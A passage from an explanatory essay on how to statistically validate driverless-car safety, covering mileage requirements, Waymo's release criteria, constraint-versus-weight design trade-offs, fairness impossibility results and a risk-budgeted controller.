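This probability is 5 percent when *rn* is −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. So 3/*n* is an upper bound on the rate with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO 21448 contains the same formula in an example about emergency brakes.

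To show that a fleet kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, the maker has to get this upper bound below the human rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance needed is

n = 3 ÷ (1.10 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in the United States. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

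*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) estimates that 6,732 pedestrians died in 2025, or 2.03 per billion miles driven. If pedestrian deaths had a separate limit set at that rate, the rule of three would require 1.48 billion miles without a pedestrian death, more than five times the distance required for all road deaths. The multiplier is one divided by the group's share of deaths, and pedestrians account for a little under a fifth. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that 1,148 cyclists died in 2025, so a limit for cyclists would require about 8.7 billion miles. Americans together drive 1.48 billion miles in about four hours, which is why the human rates are so much better known than those of any driverless fleet.

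These distances also assume that no one dies during the test. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55 percent chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. A maker can improve its chances of passing by planning a longer test that allows a few deaths.

| Deaths allowed | Miles needed for all road deaths | Miles needed for pedestrian deaths | Chance that a fleet with a fifth of the human rate passes |
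|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million | 1.48 billion | 55% |
| 1 | 431 million | 2.34 billion | 75% |
| 2 | 572 million | 3.10 billion | 87% |
| 3 | 705 million | 3.82 billion | 93% |

In every row, a fleet that is exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of passing. The maker has to choose a row before the test starts. If it planned for no deaths, had one after 200 million miles and then extended the test to 431 million, such a fleet would have a second chance to pass, and its total chance of passing would exceed 5 percent. Betschinske and colleagues say that after failing this kind of test, the maker may have to modify the system and must start again.

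Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the mileage in the top row, and at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars, so it does not yet pass this test for deaths. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

### Passing every test

Suppose a city tests a car against five limits and approves it only if it passes all five tests. If each test has at most a 5 percent chance of passing a car that breaks its limit, then the chance of approving a car that breaks at least one limit is also at most 5 percent. For example, a car that kills too many pedestrians but meets the other four limits has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the pedestrian test, and having to pass the other tests can only lower its chance of approval. This holds for any number of tests, however closely their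 results are related. Medical trials that have to succeed on two outcomes rely on the same logic.

Good cars pay for this protection. The power of a test is the probability that a car passes when it really does meet the limit. If five tests are independent and each has 90 percent power, a car that meets all five limits passes with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so the city would turn away about two good cars in five. With 20 such tests, it would turn away seven in eight. Real tests are rarely independent, since a car that brakes early will do well on several of them. Depending on how the results are related, the figure for five tests could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent.

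Restoring the overall power to 90 percent would require about 98 percent power on each of the five independent tests, which takes more data. For all road deaths, a fleet with a fifth of the human rate would have to drive about 956 million miles, with up to five deaths allowed, instead of the 705 million that give 93 percent power. Adding a constraint therefore increases the data needed to prove that the others are met.

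The 5 percent guarantee applies to a single attempt. A maker whose car fails can change the software slightly and try again. If the change did not fix the problem, the new version still has up to a 5 percent chance of passing. After 14 unacceptable versions, the chance that at least one has passed could reach 51 percent. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one that passed.

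### Testing for harm instead

So far the maker has had to prove that its cars meet each limit. A regulator could instead let a fleet operate unless the data show that it harms some group more than human drivers do. This changes what happens when a test goes wrong. Suppose the regulator checks 20 groups at the 5 percent level, and the fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for every one of them. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

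1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The regulator could expect about 29 false alarms across the 576 combinations of overlapping groups that Koopman and Widen's list allows. A fleet much safer than human drivers would set off fewer.

The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. Dividing the 5 percent among 20 groups leaves 0.25 percent for each and keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent. But stricter tests miss more real harm. Suppose human drivers would have injured two wheelchair users over the distance a fleet has driven. Six injuries would set off the alarm at the 5 percent level, and eight at the stricter level. If the fleet had tripled the risk, it would set off the alarm 55 percent of the time at the 5 percent level but only 26 percent at the stricter level.

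When data are scarce, whether a system passes a safety threshold can depend on the burden of proof. Teoh and colleagues could not tell from three crashes with cyclists whether Waymo's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. On those data, a regulator would have to fail Waymo if the rule required proof of safety, but pass it if the rule required proof of harm. Requiring proof of harm also favours makers whose cars have driven very little, because a small fleet can be dangerous for a long time before there are enough data to prove it.

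A regulator could require proof of safety for broad groups, such as all pedestrians, and treat an alarm about a small group as a reason to look for a cause. If injuries to wheelchair users looked too frequent, engineers could test on a closed track whether the cars detect wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot. These tests would give an answer much sooner than waiting for more injuries.

### Evidence that comes sooner

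Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a maker can learn about them much faster. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, which implies 93 pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, a maker using the rule of three needs only about 8.8 million miles without such a crash. That record would be good evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because a fleet could prevent most low-speed crashes and still have a rare fault at high speed.

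Near misses are even more common. Engineers can record how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a statistical distribution to the closest ones and extrapolate to a distance of zero. This works only if near misses and crashes have the same causes. A car that brakes late for pedestrians will have many near misses before it hits someone, but a car that fails to detect a particular kind of pedestrian may log none, because those pedestrians don't appear in its records.

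Scenario tests require fewer miles because they stage the dangerous situation. Suppose a city allows one illegal pass of a stopped school bus per 10 million miles, and the cars meet such a bus once every 2,000 miles. The cars may then fail at most once in 5,000 encounters. To show that they meet this limit, the maker needs 15,000 encounters without a failure, by the rule of three. It would have to drive 30 million miles to meet that many buses in traffic, but it can stage the encounters in simulation or, more slowly, on a track.

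The rate of illegal passes depends on how often the cars meet a bus and how often they fail when they do. If the maker is 95 percent confident in each estimate, it can be only 90 percent confident in the rate, because an error in either estimate could make the rate wrong. To be 95 percent confident in the rate, the maker could aim for 97.5 percent on each estimate, which would raise the number of clean encounters needed to at least 18,400. The pass-all rule needs no such adjustment, because each of its tests checks a separate threshold.

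Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, extend this reasoning to a car's whole operating domain. For each scenario, engineers use traffic data to estimate how often it occurs, and simulation to estimate how often it ends in a crash and how badly people are hurt. They multiply these and add up the results:

risk = Σₛ (frequency of scenario *s*) × (probability of a crash in *s*) × (severity of that crash)

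The sum covers only the scenarios on the list. A UN working party is developing an assessment method that combines simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures and monitoring after release. For precise requirements, such as a minimum following distance, Op den Camp and de Gelder propose that manufacturers submit a table of test cases with a pass or fail for each. A general requirement, such as avoiding every reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, also needs an argument about which collisions meet that description.

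Simulated results are evidence of safety only if the simulation resembles real driving. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed test engineers for *In the Driver's Seat*. The engineers said that simulators often get reflections, materials and sensor behaviour wrong, and that some computer-generated scenarios would never happen in traffic. A simulator could be good enough to test a car's path planning but not its camera perception. The engineers had no established method for deciding when their scenarios were realistic or numerous enough.

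Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of reducing road testing, including near-miss statistics, simulated driving and scenario tests. They found that all ten had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. Their worked example is an automatic emergency brake, which is more practical to road-test than a driverless car.

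Another way to get by with fewer miles is to count what engineers already know. In a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant objected that Kalra and Paddock's kind of calculation treats a car's mileage as all that anyone knows about it. Nobody would build an autonomous car without extensive precautions, so a better question is how much the miles add to the confidence people already have.

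Suppose that before release, engineers are 90 percent sure that a fleet's death rate is a fifth of the human rate, and the only alternative is that the two rates are equal. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be about 96 percent sure. If they had started at 50 percent, they should be only about 71 percent sure after the same miles. The method needs less driving, but the answer depends heavily on the starting figure, which usually comes from the maker. A regulator who used this method would need to examine the evidence behind that figure as carefully as the crash record.

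### After a software update

All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Once a maker changes the software, the earlier miles were driven by a different version of the system. If the maker had to discard those miles, it would need another 273 million miles without a death for every release, and it would want to change the software again long before it finished. Discarding all of them would also often waste good evidence, because a change to the screen that greets passengers, for example, doesn't affect how well the car brakes.

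How much of the old evidence still applies depends on how the system is built. If engineers change only the module that reads traffic lights, and the other modules don't depend on it, the evidence about detecting pedestrians should mostly still apply. A system trained as a whole is harder to judge, because retraining it on traffic lights could also change how it behaves near pedestrians. The maker can replay recorded encounters through the new software and look for changes in behavior, though the other road users in a replay may not react as they would on the street.

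Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, explain that Waymo combines tests of a new version with data from earlier versions that is still relevant to how the new one behaves. The company predicts the crash rate using real crashes and near misses, along with simulations of how those encounters could have turned out. The paper doesn't give a formula for how much weight to give miles driven by earlier versions.

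A gradual release limits the damage if the prediction is wrong. Suppose an update made a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers. It would kill about 11 people over 100 million miles, but the expected number of deaths over the first million is 0.11. Deaths would be too rare to reveal the fault that early, so the company has to check whether the rates of hard braking, near misses and other frequent events differ from its predictions. Waymo releases new versions in phases for this reason, with extra monitoring at the start and a cap on the fleet's mileage.

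### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo carries out a readiness review before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The review uses twelve criteria, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* summarises it for the public.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced every risk that exceeds its target |
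| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference model such as an attentive human driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
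| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving, including delays to other vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Scores in staged tests and predicted violations of the most important rules |
| Vulnerable road users | All the results that concern pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Behaviour in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
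| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each reported bug, judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed the remaining risks and resolved them on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring of cars in service catches new dangers and leads to action |

The list covers much of the same ground as Koopman's eight constraints. It includes a comparison with human drivers, a separate look at vulnerable road users, traffic law and defensive driving. It also has an entry for cars that delay other vehicles, which his list lacks, although the published wording doesn't single out fire engines or ambulances. Several of the criteria concern how thoroughly staff have done their work, so a release could fail them even if there is no sign that the car drives badly.

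Three groups at Waymo turn the results into a decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board, which approved the targets before the review began, then approves or refuses the release. A separate team writes the safety case and looks for weaknesses in the process. Favarò and colleagues chose not to publish the targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure.

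The board considers the twelve results together instead of applying the pass-all rule. Favarò and colleagues call this a "qualitative aggregation of residual risk". No criterion dominates the others, and a release doesn't have to clear them in any formal order. A failure on one indicator seldom leads by itself to a finding of unreasonable risk, but a single event can stop a release or restrict cars already in service, and both have happened.

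Besides approving or rejecting the fleet, the board can exclude conditions that the cars do not yet handle well, such as dense fog, and limit how many miles the fleet drives in each city.

### Fixed limits or a board's judgement

Waymo has a good statistical reason to have a board decide on releases instead of a fixed rule. If the twelve criteria were independent tests with 90 percent power, a release good enough to pass all of them would do so only 28 percent of the time. They aren't independent, since several use the same data, but the real figure could still be well below 90 percent. The criteria also differ in maturity. Waymo often uses a new one for information only, and lets it influence approvals once staff have experience with it. A board can also recognise that a bad score came from a flaw in the simulator, whereas a fixed rule would reject the release.

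Nobody can calculate how often such a board approves a release it should have refused. With a pass-all rule and proper tests, that figure is at most 5 percent for each attempt. A board's error rate depends on its members' judgement, and everyone in Waymo's three groups works for a company that gains from releasing its software. Even honest members could find it easier to explain away a bad result than a good one. Outsiders can't check for this without seeing the targets and scores.

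A qualitative decision could also allow the offsets that Koopman objects to. If predicted crashes with cyclists rose while all other crashes fell, the board could in principle approve the release. Favarò and colleagues don't say whether this has ever happened. They call the choice between overall statistics and acceptable behaviour in each event a false one, and they insist that a company have both. But requiring both doesn't settle what to do when one is good and the other is bad.

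Some of the board's flexibility is compatible with the pass-all rule. If a car misses its target in dense fog, the board can keep it out of fog, and the car may then meet every limit in its smaller operating domain without any limit being relaxed. A mileage cap, by contrast, reduces the total number of people hurt but leaves a pedestrian who meets one of the cars in as much danger as before. A cap is therefore a sensible precaution when the company doesn't yet know whether the rate is acceptable, but it doesn't fix a rate the company knows is too high.

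The two approaches could also be combined. A few constraints with mature measurements and plenty of data, such as those on pedestrian injuries, could have published limits that the board may not override. The board could weigh the rest, provided it published its reasons whenever it approved a release that had missed a target. With fewer fixed tests, fewer good releases would be rejected by chance, and the people with the most to lose would still have a guarantee they could check.

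### Limits for the whole fleet and for single scenarios

Researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the inspection company TÜV SÜD come closer to the pass-all rule in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*. They drew on a project to run driverless trucks on highways between logistics centres. A vehicle has to meet both "global" criteria, for the fleet as a whole, and "scenario-based" ones. For each kind, the maker has to define the limits, show that the vehicle meets them and make sure it continues to do so in service. Evidence about the maker's procedures, including conformance to standards, is a separate part of the argument.

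The authors leave open how the overall and scenario limits should fit together, and the arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a fleet may have one serious crash per 100 million miles, and engineers identify 50 dangerous scenarios and allow one serious crash per billion miles in each. A fleet that only just met all 50 limits would have five serious crashes per 100 million miles, five times the overall limit. To prevent this, the scenario limits have to add up to no more than the overall one:

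k₁ + k₂ + … + k₅₀ ≤ K

where *K* is the overall limit and each *k* is the limit for one scenario. Some of *K* also has to remain unallocated for scenarios that nobody has thought of. With 50 equal shares and nothing in reserve, each scenario could have one serious crash per 5 billion miles, and by the rule of three it would take 15 billion miles of ordinary driving to confirm one of those limits. Scenario limits this tight are practical only if engineers test them mainly in simulation and on tracks, and use the fleet's road record to check the total.

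### How other companies decide

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most of its competitors. To find out what other companies do, Song and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers grouped recurring statements into themes and let the participants correct their transcripts.

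The nine participants used requirements, crash and success rates, coverage of scenarios, certification results and their own experience to decide when testing was sufficient. None described a single threshold. One described staged releases, each with a mileage target. Another treated certification tests as a minimum and comparison with human drivers as a higher standard. A participant who had worked with structured safety arguments said that these still left "safe enough" undefined at the top level.

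The sample is small, and the researchers already knew seven of the participants or had contacts at their companies. Nobody inspected the companies' records, so the study shows only what these engineers say they do. It also includes no companies in the United States, where Waymo has its driverless fleet. The study is reasonable evidence that mixing measurements with judgement is common, but it is not evidence that this makes cars safer than fixed limits would.

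Remarks from three of the engineers support setting limits in advance. One said their company already judges results against requirements written before a test campaign begins. Two others said time and resources affected how much testing they did. Without a fixed limit, a company can stop testing when the money or time runs out and decide afterwards that the evidence was sufficient.

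## What a constraint costs, and what to do when no design meets them all

Limits written in advance also influence which car a company builds. Some design choices trade one group's safety against another's. A car that brakes earlier for people near the kerb may hit fewer pedestrians but be hit from behind more often. Engineers can settle such trade-offs with a weighted score or with constraints, and the two methods can lead to different cars.

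### Two ways to choose a design

Let *X* be the set of designs the engineers could build, and *x* any one of them. Let hᵢ(x) be the harm that design *x* does to group *i*, for example in injuries per billion miles, and let *n* be the number of groups. With a weighted score, the problem is to

minimise w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₙhₙ(x) over all x in X

Each weight wᵢ is a positive number that sets how much an injury in group *i* counts. With constraints, the problem is to

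minimise h₁(x) over all x in X for which h₂(x) ≤ k₂, …, hₙ(x) ≤ kₙ

Here kᵢ is the most harm a design may do to group *i*. The engineers can also limit the harm to every group and minimise something else, such as total harm.

A design is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other design is better for one group without being worse for another. As Boyd and Vandenberghe explain in *Convex Optimization*, the design with the best weighted score is always efficient if all the weights are positive. But some efficient designs don't have the best weighted score under any choice of weights.

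### A design that no weights will choose

Three designs are enough to show this.

| Design | Harm to pedestrians | Harm to riders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three are efficient. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so we can make the two weights add up to 1. B then scores 6 whatever the weights are. A scores ten times the riders' weight and C ten times the pedestrians' weight, so their scores add up to 10. At least one of them is therefore 5 or less, and B never ranks first. But if neither group may suffer more than 7, A and C both fail and only B is left.

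*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for problems with several objectives, calls results like B's "unsupported" and notes that weighted sums can miss them when the options are separate designs or the trade-off curve has the wrong shape. The city can find them by setting limits instead. But choosing B to meet the limit of 7 means injuring 12 people per billion miles, two more than with A or C, and the city has to decide whether the more even split is worth the extra injuries.

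The example is an argument against weighted sums, but not against single numbers in general. If the engineers squared each group's harm before adding, A and C would each score 100 and B would score 72, so they would choose B.

A company might also do better than B by mixing the other two designs. If half its fleet used A and half used C, and everyone was equally likely to meet either, each group would face a harm of 5, which is better than B for both groups. A limit on the whole fleet would allow this mixture, but a limit on each model, as Bonnefon and colleagues proposed, would rule out both A and C. The mixture works only if the company spreads the two designs evenly. If all the A cars were in the north of the city, riders there would still face a harm of 10.

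### Shadow prices

Engineers can adjust many features of a car gradually, such as how early it brakes. Suppose the best designs lie on a curve where pedestrian injuries *p* and rider injuries *r*, both per billion miles, multiply to 36. Without any limit, the lowest total is 12, with 6 injuries in each group. A limit *k* below 6 on pedestrian injuries forces the engineers along the curve, and the lowest total they can reach becomes

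T(k) = k + 36/k

The Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, is the rate at which this total would fall if the limit were slightly looser:

λ = −dT/dk = 36/k² − 1

| Limit on pedestrian injuries | Pedestrian injuries | Rider injuries | Total | Shadow price | Equivalent weight on a pedestrian injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
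| 2 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 8 | 9 |

Loosening the limit from 4 to 4.1 would reduce the total by about 0.12 injuries per billion miles. In the top row, the shadow price is zero because the best design is already below the limit.

The last column shows that each of these limits has the same effect as a weight. To find the weight, engineers use the Lagrangian, which Boyd and Vandenberghe describe as a weighted sum of the objective and the constraints. Here it is

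p + r + λ(p − k)

For a fixed λ, the term λk is constant, so it does not affect which design is best. Dropping it leaves (1 + λ)p + r, a weighted score in which a pedestrian injury counts 1 + λ times as much as a rider injury. A company that minimised 2.25*p* + *r* would choose the same car as one that obeyed the limit of 4.

A constraint therefore implies a trade-off even if the person who set it refused to name one. At a limit of 2, sparing one more pedestrian results in about nine more rider injuries. Under Koopman's rule, people don't have to agree on an exchange rate, but the limits they choose still imply one, and engineers can often calculate it. If a city finds the rate absurd, it has a reason to loosen the limit.

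### When the two methods agree

Weights can reproduce limits in this example because the problem is convex. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), an engineering paper, defines this condition using the set of all achievable combinations of harms and all combinations worse than those. If a straight line between any two points in the set always stays inside it, then for each efficient result, some choice of weights can recover it. The curve where *p* times *r* is 36 meets this condition. Designs A, B and C do not, because the midpoint between A and C is (5, 5), and none of the three designs keeps both harms at 5 or below.

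Shadow prices can mislead in such cases. With limits of 7 on both groups, the city must accept design B. Raising the riders' limit from 7 to 9 changes nothing, so its shadow price is zero and the limit appears not to affect the total. But raising it to 10 allows design A, which reduces the total from 12 to 10.

Even in a convex problem, a weight and a limit give the same design only for one state of the technology and one set of driving conditions. If the company moves its cars to a harder city, where the numbers of pedestrian and rider injuries multiply to 64, a limit of 4 still holds pedestrian injuries at 4, but rider injuries rise to 16. A weight of 2.25 instead leads to 5.3 pedestrian injuries and 12 rider injuries, because it accepts at most 2.25 more rider injuries to prevent one pedestrian injury, while the limit holds however many rider injuries it adds. Pedestrians in the harder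 city would have good reason to prefer the limit, but it would lead to 20 injuries in total instead of about 17.

The same problem arises from moment to moment on the road. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that would make a simulated car drive exactly as if it had applied its rules in order of priority. They sampled 14 kinds of scenario every 2.5 seconds, and no single set of weights worked at every sampled moment in any of them. In one episode, the weights that worked at one moment still worked a tenth of a second later in only 9 of 82 cases.

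### Small breaches and improvement beyond the limit

The sharp cutoff is the most obvious weakness of hard limits. Suppose a fourth design, D, injures 7.1 pedestrians per billion miles and no riders. Under the limits of 7, D fails and B passes. Choosing B over D spares 1.1 pedestrians per billion miles but injures six more riders. The difference between 7 and 7.1 is also too small to measure on the road, since a fleet would have to drive roughly two trillion miles before anyone could reliably distinguish the two rates from its injury record.

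Hard limits also give a company no reason to make a design safer once it meets them. A design with a harm of 7 to each group passes, and so does one with a harm of 1. If the safer design costs more, the company may well build the more harmful one.

The usual reply is to meet the limits first and then optimise, for example by minimising total harm. Radiation protection is similar. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) tells operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. It also restricts the dose to each individual, because optimisation alone could have "severely inequitable outcomes". For instance, an operator might achieve the lowest total dose by always sending the same few skilled workers into the most radioactive room.

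Britain's Health and Safety Executive combined limits on risk with a test that weighed cost against benefit. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered sites that store dangerous chemicals and divided their risks into three bands. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators had to reduce intolerable risks almost regardless of cost. For broadly acceptable risks, they had to do little more than follow good practice. For risks in between, they had to keep adding safety measures until the cost of doing more was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

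To judge this, inspectors compared the ratio of cost to benefit with a maximum called the proportion factor. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so a measure expected to prevent 0.1 deaths was worth £165,000. An operator could refuse to spend more than that at a factor of 1, but would have to spend up to £1.65 million at a factor of 10, the highest anyone had suggested. The factor was meant to rise as the risk approached the intolerable band, though HSE admitted it was unclear how quickly.

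This approach gives operators a reason to keep improving after they meet the limit. It deals less well with the sharp cutoff, because design D would still fail. A city could reduce that problem by calculating what it would give up by imposing its limits before it adopts them, and by reconsidering any limit that rules out a much safer design by a small margin.

ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) exempts patients from radiation dose limits because the limits "would often do more harm than good". A large dose during cancer treatment may save the patient who receives it. The report keeps dose constraints for people who comfort and care for patients and for volunteers in research. By the same reasoning, a hard limit is easier to justify for pedestrians who never use a robotaxi than for its riders, who get something in return for their risk.

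### Requirements that contradict one another

If the city lowered both limits to 5, designs A, B and C would all fail. Boyd and Vandenberghe call such a problem infeasible. Better engineering might produce a car that passes, but some sets of requirements are impossible to meet without perfect technology. The best-known proofs of this concern fairness in software that makes predictions about people.

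They grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because the same share of people with that rating reoffended in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the maker's kind of fairness rules out equal error rates when one group reoffends more often than the other. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended.

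The mathematics also applies to medical software, such as a program that flags patients for a follow-up examination. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 patients each, the base rate (the share of a group that has the disease) is 50 percent in group 1 and 20 percent in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy | 500 | 800 |
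| Healthy but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 80% | 80% |
| Share of ill patients missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of ill patients in each. But a healthy person in group 1 is four times as likely to get a false alarm. Chouldechova's formula shows why:

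false-alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

where *b* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flagged patients who are ill and *m* is the share of ill patients missed. If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups and *b* differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too, unless the program raises no false alarms or never detects the disease at all. To bring group 1's false-alarm rate down to 5 percent while keeping its flags 80 percent reliable, the program would have to miss 400 of the 500 ill patients in that group.

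Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They considered three requirements:

- Calibration: among the people in each group who get a score of 30 percent, 30 percent are ill, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for ill people: their average score is the same in both groups.
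- Balance for healthy people: their average score is also the same in both groups.

A short calculation shows the conflict. Let *y* be the average score of ill people and *z* the average score of healthy people. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate:

by + (1 − b)z = b, so (1 − b)z = b(1 − y)

The two balance requirements make *y* and *z* the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when *z* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the program predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three requirements only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

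Koopman's eight constraints for driverless cars don't contradict one another in this way. Most of them set a maximum for something bad, so a properly developed car that never hurt anyone or broke a rule could meet them all. Equality requirements are harder to satisfy. If a city required pedestrians and riders to benefit equally, it would have to reject a car that cut injuries by 50 percent for one group and 90 percent for the other.

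### Four ways out

When no design meets every requirement, better technology is the only remedy that sacrifices nothing but time. In the medical example, suppose engineers improved the program until 99 percent of flagged patients were ill and it missed 1 percent of ill patients. The false-alarm rates would fall to 1 percent and 0.25 percent. The gap between them would shrink from 15 percentage points to 0.75, and a hospital that tolerated a gap of one point could use the program.

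A smaller operating domain can help immediately. Waymo can keep its cars out of dense fog, and the hospital could use the program only for patients referred by a specialist, if the disease is equally common in both groups of referred patients. But people outside the smaller domain lose the benefit, and the harm may move elsewhere. If riders switch to human-driven taxis in fog, the city should count those taxis' crashes too before deciding that the restriction has made people safer.

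The city could also loosen a limit openly, following the example of radiation rules. In provisional guidance to its inspectors, HSE accepts effective doses of up to 100 millisieverts in an emergency, under certain conditions, and suggests planning for up to 500 milligrays to the whole body when workers are saving lives. HSE set these levels in advance, so nobody has to make up a limit to excuse a dose that a worker has already received. A city that loosened a limit on driverless cars could likewise publish the old and new figures, the shadow price, the group that bears the extra risk and the date on which the exception ends. That would make it harder for a company to quietly lower its standard until something passes, as Simon expected unsuccessful searchers to do.

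When fairness requirements contradict one another, loosening a limit means choosing which kind of fairness to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which. In a hospital, the choice could depend on what happens after the system flags a patient. If the follow-up is a blood test, unequal false alarm rates between groups do little harm, and missing ill people is worse. False alarms matter much more if the follow-up is risky surgery.

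The last option is not to deploy the system. This doesn't always solve the problem, because the people or machines already doing the job may break the same requirements. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result also applies to human decision-makers, so the same conflict arises when doctors estimate each patient's risk.

Suppose human drivers cause 9 injuries per billion miles to pedestrians and 9 to riders in the city with limits of 5. Design B, at (6, 6), fails both limits, and keeping it off the road leaves each group with three more injuries per billion miles. If the city set each limit at the human level, it would never keep out a car that was safer for both groups, because any car that failed would be worse than human drivers for at least one group. Limits stricter than the human level therefore need further justification, such as good evidence that a better car will arrive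 soon, since delay also leads to deaths.

A temporary, public exception seems better than a ban for a car like B, which is safer than human drivers for everyone but misses a stricter target. The case for a ban is stronger when a car leaves some group worse off than today and narrowing its operating domain would not prevent that.

### A budget for small breaches

A car's computer chooses steering and braking commands many times a second, and at some moments no available command may fully satisfy its safety condition. The computer can then accept a small breach or switch to more cautious driving. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) tested a method that limits the size and frequency of such breaches.

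The simulated car had to stay at least 3 metres from every pedestrian. Its safety condition limited how fast it could approach one, so that with 10 metres beyond the minimum it could close the gap at up to 10 metres per second, and with 2 metres, at up to 2 metres per second. A "slack variable" measured how much the car violated this condition, and the computer chose commands that kept the slack small.

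A step counted as good if the car met the condition with a margin of at least 1, and bad otherwise. At most one step in any five could be bad, and a bad step could miss the condition by no more than 3.8. The cap is just under 4 because a miss must not exceed the margin built up over four good steps, and older margins count for slightly less. Once the car had used its budget, it could switch to a stricter controller that considered the worst 5 percent of likely outcomes.

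The table shows the hardest setting, in which the car's estimate of a pedestrian's position could be wrong by up to 5 metres in each direction. Each success rate comes from 300 simulated runs. A run failed if the car came within 2.8 metres of a pedestrian. The other columns show averages over the successful runs only.

| Controller | Successful runs | Closest distance to a pedestrian | Distance from the planned path | Computing time per step |
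|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, ignoring uncertainty about position | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
| Relaxed, allowing for uncertainty | 97% | 12 m | 4.3 m | 75 ms |
| Strict | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| Budgeted, switching when the budget is spent and the computer finds no solution | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |
| Budgeted, switching whenever the budget is spent | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |

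The budgeted controllers stayed closer to the planned path than the strict one and needed less than half the computing time. But they failed in about 18 and 12 runs, compared with 6 for the strict one. Chance could explain the difference between 12 and 6, but is less likely to explain the difference between 18 and 6.

The 67 percent figure makes the budget look more valuable than it is. The controller behind that figure ignored the uncertainty about where pedestrians were, while a relaxed controller with no budget that allowed for this uncertainty succeeded in 97 percent of runs. The budget's real advantages were smaller detours and faster computation.

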